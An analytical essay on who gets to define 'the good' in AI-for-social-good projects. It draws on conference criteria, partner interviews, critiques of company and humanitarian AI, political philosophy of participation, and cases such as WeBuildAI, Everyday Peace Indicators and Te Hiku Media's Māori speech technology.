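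The new criteria still define the good from a researcher's point of view. A problem earns the top mark if it is significant and AI researchers have not adequately addressed it, so a familiar problem that residents consider urgent can score lower than a neglected one they don't consider urgent. The top mark for social impact goes to ideas that people already use or could use immediately. Wisconsin's dropout warnings would have met this test of adoption, although schools received them for years without clear benefit. Wilder and Zhou also wanted authors to say whether they had registered a trial's plan in advance, and to justify measures such as engagement with health messages by linking them to people's welfare. Neither request appears in the six criteria, and papers earn no marks under them for involving affected people.

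IJCAI, the other large conference with such a track, does judge collaboration, which is one of three compulsory criteria for 2026, alongside scientific quality and real impact. The organisers want partners to be "active shapers" of the work, and suggest that teams submitting project proposals explain how they defined their goals with these partners. However, a partner can be a government agency or another research institution, so a team could satisfy the rule by working with a police department without meeting any residents. In its 2024 call, IJCAI asked more narrowly for collaboration with "civil society stakeholders". Research papers must also be anonymous, so a reviewer can read a paper's account of the partnership but can't check it with the partner.

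Another weakness of defining social good by topic is that authors can assume research on fairness or misinformation does good without explaining how. The *Call for IR for Good Papers* for ECIR 2026, a smaller conference on search technology, requires authors to explain how their work leads to positive social outcomes.

Technical teams also narrow the goal for practical reasons. Kshirsagar and colleagues, from Microsoft's programme, write that they rely on partner organisations to define good outcomes because their own expertise is technical. They also describe early conversations in which they steered partners away from a model that would achieve everything and towards one that the available data could support. This is often honest advice, but in one of their examples, a model can recognise common fish in underwater video while the partner needs to find a very rare species, because its presence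 decides whether a development can go ahead. A model that recognised only the common fish would be accurate but useless for that decision. In such cases, Kshirsagar and colleagues recommend postponing the model to collect more data, and sometimes asking whether machine learning can help at all, which a team with a three-month grant would find hard to do.

### Whose goals gave way

Lin and colleagues interviewed community partners about their experience of this process. In 2023 the researchers wrote to 50 community organisations that had taken part in AI projects, and 14 replied. Through these and further introductions, they spoke to 16 people about 14 projects, some finished and some still running. The organisations included charities, international bodies and government agencies, and their projects covered subjects ranging from crop prices to child malnutrition. Many interviewees had hoped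 for a working tool, but only two projects had been deployed.

The partners' goals usually gave way to those of funders and technical teams. One interviewee building a platform for humanitarian data described a "perverse incentive of responding to the donor", which could lead to a product that nobody in the field wanted. Another, who worked on technology for an Indigenous language, wanted to know how many people in the community were using the model, but the university partner wanted publications, which the project produced. On a project to estimate the quality of grassland from satellite data, the organisation measured about a thousand patches of grass to train the model, but the funding and technical support ended after a year, before there was anything to use.

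The partners played an active part. A Chilean official who had asked a summer programme for help sorting environmental complaints was suspicious when the students reported accuracy above 90%, and warned them that the model might only have learned the peculiarities of its training data. But dependence on grants made it harder for partners to take charge. The interviewee from the language project wondered whether to let the university lead a funding application, because universities usually won.

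Most interviewees still thought their projects had been worthwhile. Some had come to understand their own problem better, or had learned what AI could and could not do. Others valued the publicity, which helped with the next grant, or a relationship that might lead to something more useful. One said that models nobody deployed had produced a "wow effect" among the organisation's leaders. Lin and colleagues call these "diminished goals", since people had often adopted them only after they could no longer achieve the original ones. The label seems right for the wow effect, but it is less fair to the official in Chile, whose agency ended the summer with a clearer view of a problem it would have to deal with anyway.

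In both deployed projects, the community organisation started with a specific need, helped choose the solution and built its staff's skills. One project was a chatbot that answers farmers' questions. The staff could maintain it after the university left because they had insisted on training. The other helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections, and uses a simple linear regression rather than a more advanced method.

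Lin and colleagues conclude that community organisations should jointly lead such projects from the start. This is plausible, but two successes are little evidence for it. The interviewees had initiated seven of the 14 projects, including the only two that reached deployment. If it made no difference who started a project, both successes would still fall among those seven about 23% of the time.

The figure of two in 14 is also uncertain. The researchers found projects through English-language websites and reports, which probably favoured well-funded ones, so the usual rate may be lower. But people with a complaint may have been more willing to reply, and some of the unfinished projects may have reached users since. The researchers did not interview the funders or the technical teams, who might have explained some of the failures differently.

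They also did not interview the people the projects were meant to help. Affected people appear in the interviews mostly as sources of data or as future users, much as they do in the Center for Global Development's evaluation playbook. In one project that offered health information to mothers by phone, about the only decision left to the mothers was whether to give their numbers. Many were reluctant because of earlier scams, and staff had to go out and win their trust. Sometimes an organisation refuses on people's behalf. An interviewee who worked with refugees said "they're not guinea pigs" when talking about companies that arrive with a product to try out.

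### The case for funders and officials

One good reason for funders to set the definition is that they answer for the money. Trustees, shareholders or auditors can ask what a grant achieved, and a funder that accepted any goal a grantee liked would find it hard to tell success from failure or fraud. But if a grant lasts 18 months and includes no money for upkeep, this accountability may end before anyone knows whether the system helped.

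Funders can also compare needs across places. The staff of a clinic in Mumbai know their patients far better than a foundation in London does, but they have no reason to know whether a clinic in Malawi needs the money more. Neither clinic is well placed to divide a limited budget fairly between the two. However, the applications that funders receive limit this comparison, as Wellcome found when so few came from South Africa.

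Another advantage of governments is that voters can remove them, whereas companies and foundations do not face voters. This is a strong argument for a programme like Ireland's, where the applicants worked in Ireland and the agency answered to a government elected by Irish voters. It is much weaker for foreign aid. Canadian and Swedish agencies have jointly paid for AI projects on climate and health in Africa, but a Kenyan farmer poorly served by one of these projects has no vote in either country.

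Critics argue that none of this gives funders the authority to define the good for other people. Whether or not the critics are right, the arguments for funders support some of their choices better than others. A foundation has good reason to decide how much to spend on depression and how much on drought, because somebody with an overview has to. It has much less reason to decide what recovery from depression should mean to a 19-year-old in Cape Town, or to insist that the solution involve AI. A funder can answer for its money without making every decision. The Irish agency, for example, chose the field but asked applicants to work out the measures of success with the people concerned.

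## The argument that designers should not define the good for others

Critics of AI for social good object that designers, and the funders who direct them, define the good for people who had no part in the decision. Most of these critics concentrate on one or two steps of the argument, but it is easier to test when someone sets out all four premises:

1. People disagree about what counts as good, and technical knowledge does not settle the disagreement.
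2. A project's framing decides which view of the good it pursues.
3. The people who set the framing usually do not have to live with the result.
4. The people who do have to live with it know better what would help them, or have a right to decide.

If these premises are true, designers should not set the framing alone. This conclusion is fairly modest, since designers would still have a share in the decision. Premises 1 to 3 describe how projects work. Only premise 4 gives a reason to involve affected people in particular, and it contains two different claims.

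### Whether people really disagree about the good

Green, in *“Good” isn't good enough* (2019), complains that computer scientists rarely discuss what "good" means and rely on vague notions of which parts of society are good or bad. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green uses an example to show why technical skill does not supply a definition. When cars first crowded American streets in the 1920s, many cities turned to traffic engineers as impartial experts. The engineers retimed the signals so that cars could move freely, on the assumption that efficient traffic benefited everyone. This helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. The engineers knew how to measure the flow of cars, but they could not determine by measurement whether a street was mainly for driving or for walking.

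One objection is that almost everyone agrees on some goals, such as reducing the number of women who die in childbirth. A charity can work towards that goal without first debating what is good.

But people who share an end can still disagree about means and priorities. Suppose a health ministry can pay either for software that detects dangerous bleeding in city hospitals or for ambulances in remote villages. The software would prevent 30 deaths a year, and the ambulances would prevent 25, all among women who now get no care. Officials who all want fewer deaths may still disagree about which to buy.

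The means can also be more controversial than the end. *Giving by Taking Away* (Magalhães and Couldry, 2021) discusses Project Horus, in which Microsoft and the government of Salta, an Argentine province, tried to prevent teenage pregnancy and school dropout by predicting them. Many people would support both aims, but the project relied on permanent monitoring of poor women and children. Critics attacked the surveillance, the technical errors and the project's association with anti-abortion movements.

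Technical knowledge settles some disputes. If a village's water contains arsenic and the villagers want a filter that does not remove it, a chemist can show that the filter will not make the water safe. The argument that designers should not define the good for others is therefore much more convincing about priorities and acceptable trade-offs than about whether a remedy works.

Aula and Bowles (2023), in *Stepping back from Data and AI for Good*, think criticising individual definitions of the good is no longer productive because many researchers have already done it. They would rather study who promotes "for good" initiatives and how. That may be good advice for someone studying the whole movement, but the ministry still has to decide whether software or ambulances would do more good.

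### Whether the framing decides the answer

Hardcastle and colleagues worry that "the good" may become an empty signifier, a phrase with no settled meaning. Designers could then use it to justify a project without answering for the benefits they promised. They think much of the literature treats AI as a neutral tool and overlooks the interests and framings that shape it.

Aula and Bowles describe a similar pattern across the whole field. Its promoters treat "AI for good" as a set of subject areas, so they can count any project in those areas as part of the movement. Birhane (2026), in *AI for Good*, argues that hunger and violence against women require political will and negotiation, so presenting them as problems for AI to solve misdescribes them from the start. On a more practical level, Moore points out that a charity might gain more from replacing computers that still run Windows XP than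 from formatting its data for an AI system.

A chatbot from the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, shows how a project's framing limits what people can say. The agency tested it in Kakuma and Kalobeyei, two refugee camps in Kenya. In *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, Madianou (2021) reports trying the chatbot ten times in 2020. It could tell someone in Kakuma that the cash allowance was 400 Kenyan shillings per person, but it could not answer when Madianou asked why people in the two camps received different amounts. A current language model could probably explain the difference if the agency gave it the reasons, but refugees who thought the difference unfair would still have no way to change it.

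Defenders can reply that designers are able to change how they define a problem. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, built a chatbot with Facebook for its office in Jordan, which was struggling with the number and cost of phone calls. The agency found legal and data protection problems in a pilot in 2017 and 2018, and withdrew the chatbot. Boston's ambulance service also redefined its problem after Green analysed its trips.

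In both cases, however, the organisation in charge saw a reason to change course and had the power to do so. Affected people often have no way to raise a different problem and no power to make anyone act on it. After Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines, aid agencies asked survivors for feedback only on the services each agency provided. An agency with a sanitation project collected comments on sanitation, even if people had more pressing problems. According to Madianou, when survivors raised wider concerns, agencies seldom recorded them and did not respond to the ones they recorded.

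The objection therefore weakens the premise but does not refute it. A project's framing usually determines what the project pursues, unless someone who can change the framing hears a good reason to do so in time.

### Whether the people who decide live with the result

Funders' published documents and the interviews with their partner organisations support this premise, as does evidence from humanitarian projects. An early version of the World Food Programme's chatbot came out of a hackathon, a short programming event, that the data company Nielsen organised in New York in January 2017. Developers, students, volunteer hackers and Nielsen staff took part. Many of Madianou's interviewees agreed that hackathon participants are mostly white and male and include no refugees, and Madianou observed the same at several events. Madianou also cites a survey of 49 humanitarian AI applications, all led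 by organisations from the Global North.

Madianou's own study has a similar gap, as none of the seven groups covered by its 45 interviews consisted of refugees. The groups included aid workers, donors, developers and consultants. The study is therefore good evidence about who designs humanitarian chatbots, but much weaker evidence about what refugees think of them.

A more serious objection is that charities and elected governments already speak for affected people. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined two common tests of whether one person represents another: whether the people represented authorized the representative, and whether they can hold the representative to account. Pitkin thought neither test was enough, but they are a useful start. An elected government passes both to some degree, while the World Food Programme passes neither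 for refugees, who did not choose it and cannot dismiss it.

A charity's staff may still know people's needs very well, but they also have to satisfy donors. After the typhoon, agencies set up text-message hotlines meant to make them more accountable to survivors. An earlier study by Madianou and colleagues found that the agencies used them mainly to produce reports for audits, and Madianou adds that such records help justify further funding.

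Elections give affected people more power, but not always enough. Salta's government is elected, but few, if any, of the schoolchildren in Project Horus would have voted in those elections. A majority can also vote for a system that applies mainly to a minority, such as a fraud detector for poor neighbourhoods. The objection is strongest when the voters and the affected people are largely the same, as when a city changes its bus timetable.

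Some designers do live with the results of their work. Birhane knows of small organisations whose members build technology because they care about their own communities. The argument gives little reason to object to these projects, unless they also affect people outside the community.

### What affected people know

One version of premise 4 is about knowledge. Green draws on the philosopher Sandra Harding, who argued that the usual methods for keeping bias out of science cannot detect the values that led scientists to choose a problem. If everyone on a team has always had a bank account, they may check their loan data carefully without asking how people without accounts manage. Someone without an account is more likely to ask.

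Hardcastle and colleagues would therefore start by finding out how a problem affects people and what those people already do about it. They would ask whether AI could help only after that, and they would consider making a system smaller or not using AI.

Designers may fail to learn from people even after asking them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker identified two ways of wronging someone as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when an official assumes that a welfare claimant must be lying. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's best-known example is women who were sexually harassed before there was a name for it.

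Fricker's account gives designers a reason to listen without prejudice, but it does not imply that affected people are always right. It also does not cover every failure to hear them. After the typhoon, for example, some survivors understood that agencies had left them off the lists for aid, but text messages were too short for them to explain this.

Designers can be wrong about what people want. Development agencies have long promoted the idea that farmers use mobile phones to check market prices and so get a better deal. Burrell and Oreglia, whose research Madianou discusses, studied how people used phones in China and Uganda and found several creative uses but no evidence that anyone looked up market prices. The World Food Programme later worked with Peru's government and a Dutch university on a chatbot that gives wholesale farm prices. Madianou does not know whether farmers had asked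 for it. Peruvian farmers may well want the information even if Ugandan farmers did not use it, but asking them first would have taken little effort.

One objection is that people's wishes can adapt to deprivation, so what they say they want is imperfect evidence of what would help them. But an outsider's guess may be worse, and silence does not always mean that people have lowered their expectations. Many survivors of the typhoon did not criticise the aid in public because they felt they owed a debt of gratitude for it, but some were highly critical in private. These survivors had not lowered their expectations, and an agency could have learned what they wanted by asking in a different way.

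Affected people may also lack technical knowledge. A woman knows that she is exhausted but may not know that she is short of iron, and few patients can tell whether a model will work in a new hospital. This is a reason not to leave every decision to them, but it is still worth asking them, because they know more about how a problem affects them and what they would give up to be rid of it. Designers know more about which remedies are likely to work. Each side may change its mind after hearing from the other. For example, a charity might drop its request for a chatbot after learning how often it would give wrong answers.

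Knowing their own needs better than designers do gives people a claim to be heard, but it does not by itself give them power over the decision. A designer who could learn everything relevant from a good survey would know enough to decide alone. Whether involving people also makes projects work better is a separate, empirical question.

### What affected people have a right to decide

The other version of premise 4 is about authority. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would do her good, even if her doctor knows more about surgery than she does. Similarly, people might have a right to a say over a project even if they would sometimes choose badly.

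Magalhães and Couldry appeal to this idea when they object that company projects rely on the unspoken assumption that individuals cannot define the good. Green cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that democracy increasingly depends on settling how much power experts should have over the people technology serves. Green considers it a threat to democracy when unelected technical experts make core decisions about government out of public view.

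Political philosophers call a general form of this claim the all-affected principle. Robert Dahl discussed a version in *After the Revolution?* (1970), in which everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. The principle sounds reasonable but is hard to apply, because someone has to work out who is affected.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin explained why it is difficult to form a decision-making group from the people its decision will affect. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in it. For example, if a group planning a clinic chooses a site in the north of a district, the site will affect northerners most, but a group with more southerners might have chosen the south. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and accepted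 that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

Robert Nozick raised a different objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a say in it. He imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice may change all their lives, but none of them has a right to vote on it, because some decisions belong to one person even when they matter greatly to others.

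Two narrower principles avoid some of these problems. The first gives a say to people whom a decision binds or coerces, so someone whose benefits a system can stop has a stronger claim than someone who can ignore a chatbot. *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, defends the second, which gives people power in proportion to what they have at stake. A refugee who depends on food payments would then have much more say than a taxpayer in a donor country, but the taxpayer would still have some.

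Charity is a hard case for the principle that designers should not define the good for others. A donor who pays for health advice by telephone is giving away her own money, and the people she helps do not obviously have a right to direct it. They can decline the calls. But a donor's claim to decide is weaker when people cannot realistically refuse, as when one agency supplies all the food in a camp, or when the project takes something from them, such as their medical records.

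Adapted preferences weaken the claim about authority less than the claim about knowledge. A patient whose upbringing taught her to expect little still has the right to refuse treatment. Disagreement among the people affected is a more serious problem for the claim about authority. A housing project affects both landlords and tenants, and giving "the community" authority over it does not settle which of them should prevail. Green's commitment to reducing oppression would favour the tenants, but that is a view about justice, and a vote of everyone affected might go against it.

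### "The perfect should not be the enemy of the good"

Many practitioners accept that their tools are imperfect, but believe that providing a useful tool now is better than arguing about the ideal society. Green considers this the most sophisticated of the three defences he hears from data scientists. The others are "I'm just an engineer" and "Our job isn't to take political stances".

Green replies that data scientists have no developed account of either the perfect or the good. Someone who warns against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good has assumed that the project is good, which the other side may deny. If residents believe that a policing tool will harm them, telling them not to expect perfection does not address their objection.

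Green also argues that many small improvements are possible and that people choose among them partly according to the kind of society they hope to reach, so the choice is not between a small improvement now and a perfect society later. Green borrows a distinction from the social philosopher André Gorz. A "reformist" reform accepts an existing system's aims and limits and tries to make it work better, while a "non-reformist" reform starts from what people need and looks for steps towards meeting those needs. Either can be small and practical. For example, a city could use a model to decide more efficiently which families lose their homes, or it could pay for lawyers to help families stay.

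Green's main example is pretrial risk scores. In July 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups called for ending cash bail without using such scores in its place. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted the scores, concluded that they could no longer be part of its solution. Reformers therefore had a real alternative in mind, and some of the scores' supporters came to think they had made a mistake. Whether defendants would have been better off without the scores is a separate question, because it depends on what would have replaced them.

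Green's reply is convincing against anyone who uses the proverb to avoid saying what "good" means, but less so when a remedy is clearly useful and delay is harmful. If a project would prevent two deaths a month, six months of discussion would mean 12 preventable deaths, though the discussion might lead to a better project. Affected people may also prefer an imperfect service now. It is often sensible to start with something the team can easily reverse and discuss the framing while it runs. The proverb therefore supports acting quickly in some cases, but it gives designers no reason to exclude affected people from the decision.

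### Whether companies benefit from the label

Some critics go further and argue that the phrase "AI for social good" helps large technology companies increase their power, regardless of what any single project achieves. Birhane argues that companies use it to deflect criticism by pointing to something good they are doing. Holzmeyer's *Beyond ‘AI for Social Good’ (AI4SG)* (2021) makes a similar argument about health. The companies that develop AI and stand to profit from it also shape many of these initiatives, beyond democratic control, and tend to present deep social problems as a shortage of data. Holzmeyer warns that such projects may "ethics wash" the more routine uses of AI that serve private interests and increase inequality. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet describe ethics washing as activity that looks ethical but has political or commercial motives.

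More recently, *The Perils of ‘Tech for Good’ Lie in its Politics of Helping* has linked companies' humanitarian work to how they treat their workers. It describes "virtual" assembly lines that reach into refugee camps, and argues that companies have expanded their non-commercial work partly to make up for unjust business practices.

Magalhães and Couldry offer the most detailed evidence, from a study of 18 projects and programmes at Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon that used company web pages, patent applications, legal filings and other documents. They concluded that these companies treat social good as "datafied, probabilistic, and profitable", meaning that it requires data about people, relies on predictions that are sometimes wrong, and benefits the company commercially. They consider this part of "data colonialism", in which companies take data from people's lives for profit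 much as colonial powers took land.

Two of these three features follow largely from how they chose the projects. They looked for projects that used data to help vulnerable people and left out conventional donations, so we would expect the projects to need data and many of them to make predictions. They concede that the first finding might seem tautological.

The finding about profit is more informative, because these projects came from departments that say they exist to help people. IBM said its social good work had produced nine pending patents. In 2018 Amazon invited developers to create socially useful apps that people could use only through Alexa, its voice assistant. The privacy policy for Facebook's donation button let the company use donors' data to provide a "profitable" service.

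Small companies can benefit too. In 2016 the start-up X2AI launched Karim, a psychotherapy chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, and reportedly tested it on 60 people. Madianou notes that the project got the company articles in the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian*. In the United States, X2AI's fuller version supplemented the work of therapists, but the company released Karim without making therapists available. This is a serious criticism, because the company gained publicity from giving refugees a weaker service.

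Publicity of this kind is common. Aula and Bowles analysed all 88 posts that ITU published on its AI for Good blog in 2021 and 2022. Private companies appeared as partners in 55% of them. IBM, a leading sponsor of the initiative, appeared in 14 posts. Many of the posts were mainly about what AI might achieve rather than what it had achieved.

All this is good evidence that companies gain from such work, but much weaker evidence that the label increases their power over society. None of these studies measured whether the publicity made voters more trusting or regulators more lenient. Magalhães and Couldry also admit that they relied on companies' own descriptions and could not confirm what the projects did.

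Abandoning the name "AI for good", as Birhane suggests, would probably change little if the same organisations kept similar arrangements under a new name. In the history that Aula and Bowles trace, UN agencies and technology companies had already worked together under the name "ICT for development", a movement to use information technology in poorer countries. Microsoft was among the main contributors of papers to the movement's academic conference between 2006 and 2017, and opened its AI for Good Lab in 2018. Aula and Bowles leave open whether the new initiatives repeat existing power structures, adjust them or create new ones.

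The stronger claim would also condemn projects that help people. Magalhães and Couldry write that what matters about these projects is "that they are done at all", not whether companies carry them out well or badly. One of their cases is a Facebook system that looks for posts suggesting a risk of suicide. Human moderators review the posts, and the people who wrote them may then see a helpline number or a suggestion to contact a friend. With a lower threshold for review, the system misses fewer people in danger, but moderators must read more harmless posts. Facebook hired more reviewers so that it could check more posts, a decision Magalhães and Couldry call ethically defensible. They also accept that the system probably helped many users.

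They reply that Facebook might have saved more lives by paying for local helplines. That may be true, but they do not compare the numbers, and a company could do both. They also object that a system based on prediction is bound to miss some people who need help. A midwife who has time to visit only some of her patients must also guess which of them are most at risk, and she is bound to miss some too. They ask what happens to the other 10% if Project Horus's model is almost 90% accurate. But some of that 10% may be people the model wrongly flagged as at risk, rather than people who missed out on help.

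Rejecting all company involvement would rule out projects that communities want and programmes such as the Lacuna Fund's language grants, which Google.org supported. It would be better to ask what the company gains, who pays for it, and whether people could refuse the project without losing a service they need.

### Consultation, veto, shared decision and full control

Even if designers should not define the good alone, it is unclear how much power they should give up. They could listen to affected people, take instructions from them, or do something in between, and each option depends on different parts of the argument.

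| Arrangement | What affected people can do | What its supporters have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comment while designers can still change the framing | Affected people know relevant things that designers do not |
| Veto | Refuse to take part, or stop the project | People have a right to refuse what a project would do to them, even if it would help |
| Shared decision | Help choose the problem, the beneficiaries and the measure of success | People disagree about the good, the framing decides between their views, outsiders would otherwise set it, and affected people have a right to a say |
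| Full control | Set the framing and direct the designers | All the conditions for a shared decision, and that nobody else has a comparable claim |

Consultation has the strongest support because it requires little. It makes sense even when everyone agrees on the goal, since a midwife or a patient may know why the obvious remedy will fail. But it doesn't protect people from designers who listen to them and then go ahead with the original plan.

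A veto is also easy to justify when it covers only the person who uses it. A mother who does not want calls from a charity can ask it to stop, and nobody else loses anything. A veto over a whole project is harder to justify, because a few objectors could deny help to thousands of others. The case for a collective veto is strongest when individuals cannot opt out and the project could seriously harm them, as with a system that searches everyone's records for welfare fraud. Even then, someone has to decide whether it takes one objector, a majority or an elected panel to stop the project.

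Together, the four premises best support a shared decision, provided premise 4 includes the claim about authority. People with only a veto cannot propose a better framing, so they may have to choose between the wrong project and no project. Designers keep a say in the decision because they know what is technically possible, and funders do because they answer for the money and have to compare needs across places. Affected people need the most influence over which problem to solve and what counts as success. They have less reason to choose the algorithm, unless the choice affects something they care about, such as who can see their data.

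Giving the affected people full control is the hardest option to justify in general. It requires a way to identify them and settle their disagreements, and a reason to give no one else a say. Funders, neighbours and taxpayers may all have some claim, and elephants cannot take part in decisions about a project that protects them. Full control is much easier to justify when a community uses its own money and data and the effects fall almost entirely on its members. If the speakers of a small language want to record their grandparents' stories and build a tool to search them, an outside engineer can advise them on the software but has no good claim to decide which stories to include or who may hear them.

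## Ways for affected people to define the good

Participation can cover very different decisions. In the invented telephone project, a mother might help decide what time of day the charity calls, or whether it should spend its money on calls at all.

The best-known scale of participation comes from town planning. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes eight rungs, from officials manipulating residents to residents running a programme themselves. Arnstein counted informing and consulting people as "tokenism" because residents could speak but had no guarantee that anyone would act on what they said. A scale with five degrees is enough for the telephone project.

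| Degree | What the mothers do | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn that a model selects whom health workers phone | Nothing, though each mother can refuse her own calls |
| Consulted | Comment on the messages and the timing of calls | Usually details of the design, if the staff act on the comments |
| Direct input | Judge which of two women needs a call more, and their answers become the model's rule | The design and the measure of need, within the options the team offers |
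| Shared decision | Hold seats on the committee that approves the plan | The problem, the measure and the design, jointly with the staff, and whether to build if the committee can refuse |
| Control | Hold the budget and the data, and hire the technical team | All four, so they could pay for bus fares instead of a model |

PACT, the procedure based on capabilities, aims for a shared decision, while most funders who ask for community involvement expect only consultation.

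Designers can learn from people without giving them any say. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies usually develop recommender systems, the software that suggests songs or news. The designers choose the goal and then observe what users click. A click may change the next version, but users cannot object that clicks are the wrong measure. Participatory design, by contrast, began in the Scandinavian labour movement, where early projects helped trade unions influence the technology their members used at work.

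### Models that vote for people

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff decided where each donation went. One person might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day, and staff often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with the charity designing an algorithm to recommend recipients. The main choice was how to balance short drives against giving food to those in greater need.

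Three staff members took part, along with eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. They built the algorithm in six steps:

1. **Factors.** From earlier interviews with such people, the researchers selected eight factors, including travel time, neighbourhood poverty and weeks since the last donation.
2. **Comparisons.** Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get the food. Software then found the weights that best fitted the answers. A recipient's score is β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a factor and each β is how much it matters to that participant.
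3. **Rules.** Those who continued also wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model.
4. **Choice.** The researchers showed each participant both models without saying which was which, and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the model from the comparisons and five chose their own rule.
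5. **Voting.** For every donation, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients. A Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* options, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place none.
6. **Decision.** A staff member sees the top twelve recipients, and how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

The same person could express different priorities depending on how the researchers asked. One staff member considered travel time when she compared recipients, but favoured poorer neighbourhoods when she wrote a rule. She chose the model built from her comparisons because she found it more practical. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose the model built from his rule, although it predicted only 76% of his later answers, against 90% for the other model. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

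The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. All but one wanted unequal weights, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three staff members took part, each of their models had about five times as many votes as a recipient organisation's.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, and *WeBuildAI* reports better results than the staff had achieved. Inequality between recipients fell from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 means that every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one recipient gets them all. The median poverty rate in the areas that got food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

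It is hard to tell how much of this was due to participation. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so some of the gain in equality probably came from no longer relying on busy staff's memory. Random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, but a rule that the staff wrote alone might have, and the researchers did not test one. The simulation also assumed that any organisation that was open and handled that type of donation would accept the food, whereas real staff have to find someone who answers the phone.

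The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Eight staff members of recipient organisations spoke for them instead, one of whom worked at an animal shelter. These obstacles can be overcome. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) describes how clients of a similar charity in Colorado give feedback, volunteer and make decisions about its programmes, though that charity has direct contact with its clients.

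412 Food Rescue now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits research with Lee for identifying the important factors, but the ranking it describes does not use votes. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have waited longest. In 2019 the charity's staff gave these two factors the most weight, while the other groups weighted the factors more evenly. One volunteer worried at the time that the staff cared too little about poverty and access to food. The tool leaves out food insecurity because the data have gaps in some of the places where it operates. That may be the whole explanation, but the priorities in use still look more like the staff's than like the compromise the four groups reached.

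Even a faithful compromise would have covered only the options on offer. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes this objection to methods that add up individual preferences, using school assignment as its example. A family can rank the schools that exist, but it can't use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby. Similarly, the food rescue participants could say which pantry should get the milk, but not that the charity should buy refrigerators for the small pantries that had to turn milk away.

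### Communities that write their own measures

Everyday Peace Indicators, a method that does not involve AI, asks people what to count. Pamina Firchow and Roger Mac Ginty developed it in 2012 because they were dissatisfied with the usual ways of measuring peace, according to *Measuring Peace from the Bottom Up with the Pasto Indigenous Group*. Peace Science Digest describes four stages. Focus groups list the signs they use to judge whether life is peaceful. The wider community votes on the list in two steps. Evaluators then use the list to assess a programme, and survey the community repeatedly to see whether perceptions change.

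Rethinking Security's *Everyday Peace Indicators* (2022) reports that 1,500 people took part in 144 focus groups in Afghanistan, and that one of the most common signs of peace was "we see girls going to school". A count of violent deaths would miss this, because families can be too frightened to let their daughters out even in a district with no killings. The International Republican Institute's *How Should We Measure Peace?* lists signs from early pilots in four African countries, including being able to go to the shops without fear of attack and an army that stays out of police work. Before the pilots, Peace Policy suggested that people might even mention adopting stray dogs, since it shows that a household has food to spare.

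People can use the method to influence a project's design as well as how it is measured. In Pakistan, local groups applied it to six projects in 2023 and 2024 and held focus groups before they designed anything, according to Peace Insight's *How communities shape their own peace*.

A local list of indicators is hard to use elsewhere. Researchers who worked with the Pasto people in Colombia collected 965 indicators from five reservations and reduced them to 40 that might suit all 32 reservations. The shorter list allows a funder to compare more places but includes less of what any one village said. Foedit, in *Everyday Peace Indicators*, describes a similar worry about a project to share 17,000 indicators with the public without losing their meaning. Voting on indicators can also remove one that matters a great deal to a few people, such as whether herders can reach a well. Even with a perfect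 list, establishing impact requires a comparison with similar villages.

Interviews about people's values can produce tests for AI. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who try to repair harm instead of punishing it, and turned their values into questions about a language model's replies. One asks whether the reply avoids words such as "punishment" and "should". Another asks whether it helps practitioners notice their own bias. Few developers would have thought of either question. However, a model could pass the first test by avoiding the word "punishment" while still recommending one. The researchers had not yet finished testing any models when they described the method.

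### A community that holds the data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, uses its archive of broadcasts going back to 1990 to build speech technology for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It aims to help restore the language as native speakers pronounce it. The station owns the archive, employs its own engineers and decides when a model is good enough to release.

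*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which this control mattered. The station's speech-to-text model tended to lose words when a second person began to speak. The engineers trained a new version that largely corrected this and made fewer errors overall. But the station's language specialists found a new fault when they read the transcripts. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *whakarongo* (to listen) as "hakarongo", though everyone spells it with "wh". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua".

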